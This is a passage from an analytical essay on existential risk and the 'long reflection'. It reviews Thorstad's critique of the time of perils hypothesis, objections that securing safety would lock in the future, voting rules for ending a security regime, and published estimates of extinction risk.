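Ord's plan and most of its alternatives assume that existential risk can fall to a very low level and stay there. David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the early growth model, sees little reason to expect this. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that a civilization in great danger has only a short future to protect, unless the danger soon drops sharply and never returns. He is arguing against the many writers who believe both that existential risk this century is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

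### What a constant risk leaves of the future

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century has the same value v if humanity survives it, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

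If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Suppose people could eliminate this century's risk but could not reduce the risk in later centuries. The value of the future would rise from four centuries to five if the risk is 20% per century, and from 999 to 1,000 if it is 0.1%. The gain is one century in both cases, because people who get through this century safely still face the usual risk in the next. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, however high the risk was to begin with. Cutting it by one percentage point therefore gains less when the risk is higher. That cut adds 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20%, and 0.5 centuries if it is 2%.

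A century of life for billions of people is worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable. But one century is worth far less than the figures in *Astronomical Waste*. Even if people today could reduce the risk in every future century at once, the value would not come much closer to those figures. If the risk is 20% a century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

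The model's assumption that later centuries are worth about as much as this one is weaker. Thorstad also considers cases where the value of a century grows in proportion to time or to its square. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5 or 4.5 centuries, respectively. But growth could be far more sudden. If settling other star systems made each century a billion times as valuable after 500 years, the future would be worth more than a billion present centuries, even at a constant risk of 20%. Thorstad doubts that people would expand so aggressively, and points out that demographers expect the population to shrink. Even if such growth is possible, it offers little support for waiting, because a civilization should then try to reach the valuable centuries quickly.

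### How far and how soon the risk must fall

Thorstad thinks the best way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical future is the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the period lasts N centuries at a risk of r each, and the risk afterwards is q a century. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

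fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is never more than one century. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
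| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

Reducing existential risk now has high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to make large sacrifices to stay alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

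### Wisdom, wealth and settlements in space

People usually think risk is high because of new technology. Thorstad argues that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, since later technology will be even more powerful. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain how people will learn to control what they invent.

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its judgment, and he saw wisdom as the solution. Ord takes up the idea and treats humanity as a single young agent that may yet acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how it would make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. If the world became fully united, a government that used to answer to 5% of the world's people would answer to everyone, but this would give it at most twenty times as much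 reason to prevent extinction. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations could make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The factor of twenty measures how much a government would care about the danger, which may be a poor guide to how far the danger would fall. If rivals build dangerous weapons mainly because they fear each other, uniting them might remove the motive altogether. But the argument also depends on the world being likely to unite within a few centuries, which nobody has shown.

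Thorstad considers the argument from wealth, that richer societies pay for more safety, one of the best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised model was meant to answer his complaint about consumption, but two of his other doubts remain. The first is that money can't buy protection that depends on technology nobody has, and that the technology may bring dangers of its own. Stockpiles of food would help people survive an asteroid impact, for example, but full protection would require the ability to deflect asteroids, and anyone who could do that could also steer one towards the Earth. The second is that governments may refuse to pay, since each would rather leave the expense to others and most of the benefit would go to people not yet alive to vote.

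Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that these hazards make up a tiny part of the total existential risk, and Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive the larger dangers. A ship could carry an engineered disease there, and a few colonists could hardly stop a superintelligent AI that had taken control of the Earth.

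Settlements around distant stars might offer more protection. If ten of them each faced an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 10 million. Thorstad grants that distance might eventually protect people, but he expects this to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

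Thorstad's criticisms leave out what may be the strongest argument for a sharp fall in risk, which is that advanced AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, so his conclusion covers only the other routes to safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of his work, argues that such an outcome from AI doesn't seem wildly unlikely, even if the odds are against it.

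### What one act can change

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticizes how other writers calculate the value of safety. One mistake, he argues, is to treat cumulative risk as though a single act could change it. In 2013, Bostrom supposed that a billion people might live on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ future lives. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

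The multiplication is correct, but the risk is the total over ten million centuries. For civilization to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century. Anyone who puts the present risk at 20% is therefore assuming it will become about 100,000 times smaller. People alive today may be able to influence the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but later generations will control the rest.

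Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. If the present generation runs a one in ten risk, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Each of them would be tempted to leave the sacrifice to its successors, and nobody can punish people who haven't been born yet. An act that led to lasting security could still transform the cumulative risk, but it is a mistake to count on that without an argument.

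Thorstad also objects to calculations that ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a measure doesn't reduce. His example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on the Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, their method gives a cost of about 13 cents for each year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, because humanity would probably die out in some other catastrophe long before the million years were over. If the spending reduces the danger only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities.

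Removing one danger may give a civilization very little extra time to think, because the background risk from other dangers remains. Suppose existential risk is 20% per century and pandemics account for five of those percentage points. Eliminating pandemics would raise the chance of surviving the next two centuries only from 64% to about 72%.

### Deliberating in permanent danger

Without lasting security, civilization has no safe period in which to reflect. If people spent two centuries on a decision at a risk of 20% a century, there would be a 36% chance that nobody was left to use the result. Any survivors would still face the same risk and could expect only another four centuries.

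Waiting might still be worthwhile if it led to a much better decision. Suppose people can improve every later century somewhat by deciding now, or by more if they deliberate first, and that life goes on as usual in the meantime. At a risk of 20% a century, civilization has a 64% chance of surviving a two-century deliberation, so deliberating is worthwhile if it makes the improvement at least 1.56 times as large (1 divided by 0.64). A 1,000-year deliberation would have to make the improvement more than nine times as large, and MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection about five billion times as large. At a constant risk of 1% a century, the 10,000-year reflection would have to make it only 2.7 times as large. Thorstad's argument therefore counts heavily against a long reflection if the risk stays near 20%, but much less if it settles at a moderate level, even one too high for an astronomical future.

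### Risk by the century or by the step

Thorstad's models give each century its own risk. In the discussion of the forum *Summary* of *Three mistakes*, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that much of the danger may come from particular transitions. He compared humanity to a boat's crew. A sailor might fall overboard at any time, which is a state risk, or while raising the sail, a transition the crew needs to make only once.

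In his example, raising the sail carries a 50% risk, the boat is otherwise safe, and nobody knows when the crew will try to raise it. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. By this rule, the chance of an attempt is one in three in the next century, one in four in the following century if the crew still hasn't tried, and so on. The risk of disaster in the next century is therefore one in six, or about 17%.

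If that 17% risk recurred every century, the chance of survival would be 16% after ten centuries and about 1 in 83 million after a hundred. In the sail example, it is 58% after ten centuries and 51% after a hundred, and it never falls below 50%. A high risk estimate for this century is therefore compatible with a good chance of a very long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about dangers that may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it poses no risk in any century. Part of a 20% risk estimate may come from uncertainty about whether such a danger is possible, and that part does not recur every century.

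Another participant replied that the analogy is circular. Nuclear weapons stayed dangerous after they were invented. On this view, state risk has been growing since early humanity, and calling the next step a transition is no reason to think it will be different. Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear war but thought most of the risk from AI is transition risk.

The sail example shows that nobody can tell how long civilization will last from the size of this century's risk alone. It doesn't show that a single step would be enough to lower the risk, or that civilization would be safe afterwards. Civilization can safely spend centuries learning to take that step only if the risk is already low while it learns.

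### Whether a small chance of safety is enough

Cotton-Barratt also argued that people can act without knowing whether risk will fall. If no arrangement of society would keep risk very low, the future is unlikely to be very large whatever people do. If some arrangement would, people will probably make some effort to find it. He thought the important question was whether they had any chance of reaching it, not whether they were likely to.

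The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell defends a similar view. In *x-risk agnosticism*, he accepts that risk may stay constant, but thinks people should also give some credence to futures in which it falls to a sustainably low level. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk will be 20% per century for two centuries and one in a million per century after that. In that case, removing this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries, so the 1% chance contributes about 1,600. If risk is otherwise constant, the other 99% contributes about one century. The chance of a lasting fall would have to be below about 1 in 160,000 before it contributed less than the constant-risk case.

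If the risk per century is constant, removing this century's risk gains one century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Being unsure which figure is right therefore doesn't change the expected gain. Only a chance that the risk is high now and will later fall makes the gain astronomical.

Thorstad replied in December 2025, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that people are not entitled to a figure like 1% without an argument for it. The hypothesis claims that risk is very high today, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will stay that low for a million years or more. He sees no obvious reason to put the probability of all this near 1%, or even near 1 in 100,000. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, and his example is one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He adds that relying on several such claims quickly lowers the combined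 probability, since three independent claims with a 1% chance each have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

Commenting on that essay, Yetter-Chappell said that his 1% was an illustration. He objected that *High risk, low reward* had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, which falls far short of showing that its probability is negligible. He also found a lasting fall in risk far more credible than endless carols. There is good reason to agree, since people want to survive and will presumably keep working towards it. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was just a subjective judgment.

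Yetter-Chappell seems right that doubt about the time of perils hypothesis is not enough reason to dismiss it, and Thorstad is right that its probability needs support. Even if a small chance of security is enough to make safety the priority, it does not reduce the risk of waiting.

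## The case that securing safety first already settles the future

Thorstad doubts that civilization can become safe enough for a long reflection. Other critics grant that it might, but object that getting there would settle many of the questions people hoped to reflect on. For instance, a world government might end nuclear war, but whether to have one is among the largest decisions anyone could want to postpone. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* set out this objection in August 2020, a few months after *The Precipice* appeared.

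### Decisions made on the way to safety

Stocker starts with nuclear war because its technology is fairly well understood and the danger comes mainly from politics. He thinks eliminating the risk of nuclear war would take a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Pandemics and AI may call for similar changes. MacAskill also imagines that people might enhance their own intelligence before they begin reflecting, although whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would be reflecting on. Stocker expects that later generations could repair some mistakes, such as environmental damage, but probably couldn't undo changes to the human species or certain political reforms.

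The route to safety could also affect how people judge it afterwards. Aristotle, MacAskill's example of moral error, lived in a society that depended on slavery, and Stocker suspects that philosophers in a secure world would defend whatever had made them secure. If their ancestors had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI minds along the way, they might be reluctant to conclude that those minds mattered. This problem may be harder to solve than the political one, because a constitution can preserve people's right to change course without making them want to.

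According to the EA Forum's entry on the long reflection, one might conclude from such cases that if reducing risk nearly always means giving up options, it makes little sense to divide the future into a stage for safety and a later stage for reflection. But the number of options lost varies enormously, from almost none with better vaccines to perhaps a great many with a world state.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, gives an example in which eliminating extinction risk does more harm than good. In the example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilization by 5%. The expected value of the future would be 95% of that of a safe and free one with the government, compared with 99% without it.

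The answer changes if the risk is larger. Ord puts existential risk over the coming century at 1 in 6, and a government that removed all of it would be worth a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value. Few measures would remove all of it, though. Ord estimates that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth, raising the chance of getting through the century from 83.3% to 85%. A permanent loss of 2% would cancel that gain.

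### The question put to Ord

Aaron Gertler, a forum moderator, collected questions for Ord in March 2020. One reader liked Ord's three-stage plan but asked whether reaching security might require people to lock some things in before they had any chance to reflect. Much stronger policing and global governance could lead to permanent totalitarianism or norms of caution so extreme that they stifled free thought. Avoiding a disastrous AI system might also require people to decide, at least roughly, what they ultimately valued.

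*The Precipice* accepts part of this argument. In notes that MichaelA quotes, Ord says that protecting humanity's potential involves locking in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe, which he sees as in tension with his principle of minimizing lock-in. He resolves this by accepting a few constraints to prevent the much greater lock-in that a catastrophe would bring. He would prefer even this commitment to be very difficult to overturn rather than impossible, like a constitution. He also allows that some ethical questions may be more urgent than security, and wants people to look for them while still working to become safe.

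On this view, some lock-in comes before the reflection, but it can be small. Whether it can be small depends on what people have to prevent.

### When a few people could destroy civilization

The reader took the phrase about policing and governance from Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or at least tolerable. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make civilization's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this, Bostrom means that governments have little ability to prevent crimes, that the world has little ability to solve global problems together, and that people's motives vary so much that a few would use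 a destructive technology.

One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear explosive from easily available materials. He describes a system that might protect it, in which everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. Every country would have to take part, because if even one government failed to watch its citizens, someone could destroy cities anywhere.

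The surveillance would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a million people could destroy civilization and each has a one in a million chance of trying in any given year. On average, there would be one attempt a year. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a hazard of about 1% a year. To reduce the hazard to 1 in 95,000 a year, the most that a 10,000-year reflection can tolerate, they would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. If only ten governments had the same power, inspectors could watch only those ten.

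Several limited measures may be able to replace a single drastic one. If police stopped 99% of attempts to release an engineered disease, and vaccines, protective equipment and early detection defeated 99.9% of the rest, the hazard would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. To stop that many attempts, the police might need to watch only laboratories and the suppliers of dangerous materials. But this estimate assumes that the two layers fail independently, and an attacker skilled enough to evade the police may also know how to get around a vaccine. The approach also requires that a defence exists, and it is hard to think of anything comparable to a vaccine for a home-made nuclear bomb.

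Bostrom's definition of devastation is also broader than existential catastrophe. It includes any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. These would be among the worst events in history, but civilization might recover from them. A society that wanted only to avoid existential catastrophe could therefore manage with less control than one trying to prevent every disaster on this scale, as long as the disasters weren't frequent enough to wear it down.

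Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can be temporary. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the danger would end once people could afford adequate protection against them, so surveillance might be needed only until then. But broad controls can delay that protection. Rules against dangerous pathogen research may also slow work on vaccines, and a regime that suppresses both will remain necessary for longer.

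### A world state that nobody can remove

A world state that people set up for a good reason might long outlast that reason. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that fear of global catastrophe could help justify such a state, and that it might be more dangerous than the problems it was supposed to solve. Totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken when a leader died and less committed successors took over, or when people could see that life was better in freer countries. Under a world state, people would have no freer countries to compare it with, and a dictator who could extend his life would have less need of a successor.

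Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

These guesses allow a rough comparison with the risk of extinction. If a totalitarian world state would be as bad as extinction, and any world state would remove all other existential risk, then uniting the world gives a 75% chance of a good outcome. Independent countries would have the same chance over 1,000 years if the risk of extinction were about 1 in 3,500 a year. At 1 in 1,000 a year, their chance would be only 37%, and uniting would be much safer. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be 90%, and staying separate would be the better choice.

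The comparison probably exaggerates the danger of a world state, because extinction is permanent and a government may not be. A regime with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 63% chance of collapsing within 1,000 years. The reachable universe would shrink by about 0.00002% in that time, so the survivors could still reach nearly all of what we can reach now. This is a good reason to fear extinction more than most kinds of tyranny.

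It is a weaker reason if the regime causes enormous suffering. Stocker worries that people might escape extinction only to build something like a slave-owning oligarchy that rules the galaxy. Forethought adds that there is almost certainly no limit to how bad the future can be, though there may be a limit to how good it can be. If so, survival under some regimes would be worse than extinction.

### How AI could make an institution permanent

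The hope that every regime eventually falls is based on experience with institutions run by people. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them for millions of years or more.

Forethought describes how this could work. Human officials die, change their minds and reinterpret old rules, but an AI system can store exact copies of itself in many places. If one copy drifted from its original goals, the others could detect this by comparing it with a stored version, and replace it. A superintelligent system assigned to enforce a constitution could do so for an astronomically long time and could prevent anyone from changing it.

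A temporary arrangement can become permanent. In Forethought's example, a dictator who secures power for ten years uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, he can use it to entrench himself indefinitely. A short emergency may therefore settle the future if it happens just before AGI becomes available.

The same technology could protect a free society. An AI system might enforce a single rule against weapons that could kill everyone, and leave people to decide everything else. This would leave far more open to reflection than enforcing a whole ideology would. But whoever wrote the rule would still have to decide, for example, whether killing everyone included destroying digital minds, and how great a risk a new experiment could carry before the system stopped it. Forethought lists the values given to early AI systems and the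 first legal protections for digital minds among the choices that may have lasting effects. A narrow rule would still involve such choices, though it should involve fewer than an ideology would.

### Preventing every irreversible change

Once civilization was safe, it would still have to leave its future undecided for centuries or more. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that this would require a world government much more intrusive than one that had only to prevent nuclear war, asteroid impacts and pandemics. People constantly make small local choices about work, families, language and technology, and many of these choices push in the same direction. Within a few decades they can add up to a change that nobody decided to make and that would be extremely hard to reverse. The government would have to prevent all such changes for centuries.

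Hanson also thinks this regime might never end. Generations who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal, and many as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely. He does allow that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about an especially important decision.

His objection applies most clearly to a period of reflection that forbids all practically irreversible change, which its supporters don't seem to want. Ord compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries while ordinary life went on. He writes that people could act before they finished reflecting, as long as they were confident enough about the broad shape of the future they wanted before taking each step that might lock in a large part of it.

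A reader asked MichaelA how anything short of a totalitarian world government could stop people from taking such steps on their own. MichaelA replied that the reflection needs to prevent only those actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. He admitted that nobody had a detailed plan for this, but thought that a civilization that had made itself safe would probably have found some of the answers already.

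One could narrow the ban further, to changes that are irreversible even in principle. Extinction clearly qualifies, but it's less obvious what else does, because people with enough money and determination could perhaps reverse almost anything short of it. This ban may therefore cover too little, and it would allow the slow drift that Hanson describes. Banning whatever is very hard to reverse would prevent much of that drift, but it would require controlling much of everyday life. A workable rule would probably ban a short list of deliberate acts, such as sending self-copying probes to other stars, and allow culture to change in the meantime.

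Even a short list may be difficult to enforce. Stocker points out that the first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be in its interest. The more likely it seems that someone will break it, the less anyone gains by waiting. He infers that everybody would know the reflection could not be completed, unless authoritarian institutions prevented people from acting in their own interest.

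That inference is too strong. If every group would rather see the reflection completed than be the first to break the agreement, and trusts the others to wait, none has a reason to break it. But that trust would have to last a very long time. If 100 groups could break the agreement and each had a 0.01% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that none did would be 37% over a century and practically zero over 10,000 years.

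A 10,000-year reflection would also require about 500 generations to sacrifice for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Stocker suggests that such a reflection might be possible only if people lived long enough to see it end, but whether to extend life that far is one of the decisions the reflection was supposed to consider.

He thinks the best reply to his own argument is that machines might make the reflection very short. A computer the size of a planet might perform a million times as many computations in one second as all human minds have performed in history. If computation alone can answer moral questions, such a machine might need only a few days. That would avoid most of the problems of holding the world still, but people would have to survive long enough to build the machine, and they would make many irreversible choices before then. The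 reply therefore answers Hanson better than it answers Stocker's original objection.

### Whether people could end the regime

A regime set up for safety would do much less harm if people could end it once the danger had passed. Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority for irreversible choices, and Forethought recommends reauthorization clauses, under which a major treaty expires unless its members renew it. Both rules have to keep the regime in place while it is needed and let people end it later.

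An example shows how these aims conflict. Ten equal blocs of countries vote every ten years on whether to end a security regime. While the danger lasts, each bloc has a 20% chance of voting to end it anyway, because it is careless or expects to benefit. Once the danger is over, that chance rises to 80%. If Hanson is right that people would grow attached to the regime, it might rise only to 30%. Assuming that the blocs vote independently, the results are:

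| Votes needed to end the regime | Chance that it ends too soon during a century of danger | Average wait for it to end after the danger, at 80% | Average wait at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | almost 100% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 4 of 10 | 72% | 10 years | 29 years |
| 6 of 10 | 6% | 10 years | 210 years |
| 8 of 10 | 0.08% | 15 years | 6,300 years |
| 10 of 10 | 0.0001% | 93 years | 1.7 million years |

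If any one bloc can end the regime, the regime gives almost no protection. Requiring all ten to agree before it ends protects very well, but the regime may then outlast any reason for having it. A simple majority does fairly well on both counts, so the two aims can be partly reconciled. In practice, though, the votes would not be independent. A few quiet decades might make every bloc careless at once, and one frightening incident might make them all vote to continue.

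The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced a milder version of both problems. Any member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, and when that ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. They had good reason to, since the danger had not passed, but the members of a security regime could always give that reason for extending it.

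Voters would also need to know when the danger had passed. If police in the earlier example had been intercepting about one attempt a year, fifty years without an attempt would be strong evidence that something had changed. But it might only mean that surveillance was deterring people, and that attempts would resume as soon as it stopped. The regime would also control most of the evidence, and its officials might exaggerate the danger to keep their powers. Independent inspectors could help with the exaggeration, but they couldn't find out what would happen without surveillance unless someone risked relaxing it.

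A condition based on moral agreement would be even harder to meet. When the interviewer Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the reflection might turn into ordinary politics, Ord said it should aim for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years. Making that consensus a condition for ending emergency powers would give the people who held them an excuse to wait indefinitely, though it seems reasonable as an ideal for discussion.

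A vote to end the regime also achieves nothing if the rulers ignore it. An AI system able to enforce a constitution could presumably also enforce an expiry date, which would make the promise to end the regime far more believable. But if nobody could change the date, the protection would end then even if the danger remained. Allowing extensions would solve that problem but bring back the original one, because somebody would have to decide whether an extension was justified.

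Dividing the powers may help more than finding the perfect voting rule. One agency could inspect laboratories, another could monitor nuclear materials and a third could watch the largest computing centres, each with its own budget and renewal date. Closing one agency too early would then expose civilization to one danger instead of all of them, and never closing it would leave later generations with an unnecessary inspectorate rather than a world dictatorship. This arrangement works best when few people can cause the catastrophe. If a million people could do it at home, the police would have to watch their homes, and it is hard to see how any division of powers could keep that enforcement narrow.

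## How large is the risk in each year of waiting?

The risk in each year affects how long people can safely wait and how much control they should accept for safety. Calculations about waiting often assume a risk of 0.1% a year. Published estimates range from about 0.0001% to nearly 0.2%. The lowest estimate covers only natural disasters, and it is the only one supported by much evidence.

### What humanity's long survival reveals

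Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the time humanity has already lasted to estimate an upper bound on the natural risk of human extinction. If a constant yearly risk would have made surviving this long very unlikely, it is probably too high. The risk can't be measured by counting past cases, because there are none, and adding up known dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would leave out any that nobody has discovered.

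The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. A natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year would have given it only a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. The bound changes with the length of the record and with how much luck one is willing to believe in:

| Record of survival | Yearly hazard that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Yearly hazard that gives a 1 in a million chance |
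|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils in Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are the chances of the record occurring at a given rate, not the chances that the rate is that high, which would also depend on one's prior beliefs.

The bottom row counts the whole genus as surviving, which is generous because other species of *Homo* have died out. Counting only our own species makes the bound ten times looser, but only because its record is shorter. Evidence from other mammals favours the stricter bound. Most estimates of their extinction rates fall below it, and the highest is about 1 in 560,000 a year.

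A long record of survival could still be misleading if only long-lived species produce scientists. Suppose it always took 200,000 years to get from the first modern humans to people who could date fossils. Anyone who tried to estimate the risk would then find at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their world was, so the length of the record would not help them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this selection effect matters. When they modelled the arrival of scientific observers as a single chance event, the bounds loosened by less than a factor of two, however slow the process was on average. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would be those that got there unusually fast, so they would have a short history. The bias becomes severe only if an early arrival is practically impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that it is, because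 some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their doubt seems reasonable, although art and tools fall far short of science.

At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years but only about a 32% chance of surviving a million years, the longest period of reflection MacAskill has mentioned. The real chances should be better, since the rate is an upper bound and people may learn to deflect asteroids.

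However, the bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined since prehistory. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites Seth Baum's warning that the bound does not account for how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

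### Ord's estimates of human-made risk

Human-made dangers have no comparable record, so people have to rely on judgment. The best-known estimates are Ord's in *The Precipice*. He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and gave these figures for its parts:

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 |
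| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the three |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |

More than half of Ord's total comes from AI. A civilization that postponed superintelligent AI would avoid much of that risk while it waited, so the non-AI risk is a better estimate of the risk of waiting. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all the non-AI risks is the overall chance of survival (5/6) divided by the chance of surviving AI (9/10), or 92.6%. That leaves a risk of 7.4% a century, or about 0.08% a year. Combining Ord's separate figures for the non-AI risks gives 8.7% a century instead, because he rounded them.

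Even 0.08% may include dangers that don't grow with time. Nearly all of it comes from engineered pandemics and the two broad categories below them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 essay by MichaelA, lists nanotechnology, permanent dystopias, radical scientific experiments, aliens and microbes from other planets under the "other" category. People could postpone some of these too, by not doing the experiment or not bringing back the microbes. The dangers that most clearly build up year by year are nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters, which McAleese put at only 0.003% a year in total. Ord's figures therefore allow for a risk from waiting of between 0.003% and 0.08% a year, depending on how much of the remainder is state risk.

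The risk also depends on what people do while they wait. McAleese points out that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI already allows for serious efforts to make it safe. A society that neglected AI safety during a long deliberation would presumably face more risk than Ord's table implies.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the total without AI were wrong by that much, the chance of surviving 1,000 years could be anywhere from 10% to 77%. MichaelA thought a factor of three was surprisingly precise, and suspected that some estimates might be wrong by orders of magnitude. Specialists surveyed in 2008 put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's total. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that both figures are subjective, and may be similar only because people have influenced one another.

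In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed his four best-known risk estimates and found that none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. Nuclear risk, in his view, had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in two years, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for nuclear risk work had withdrawn.

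He saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI. Vaccines had arrived much faster than experts expected, but risky research on pathogens continued. Governments had begun to take AI seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. This revision is more than two years old, so its assessment of AI may be out of date.

### What the forecasters concluded

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Clancy took his pandemic forecasts, ran from June to October 2022. Clancy writes that experts and superforecasters first answered questions alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated in mixed groups. They could revise their answers after each stage. Since the organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, they rewarded accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they rewarded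 people for predicting other participants' answers.

The table below shows the median forecasts for 2100. The top two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the third from a reader's comment on that announcement, and the pandemic figures from Clancy. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
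|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% |

The forecasts for extinction, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, come to about 0.08% a year for the experts and 0.013% for the superforecasters. The experts' rate happens to match Ord's total without AI, but the experts' figure includes AI and counts only extinction.

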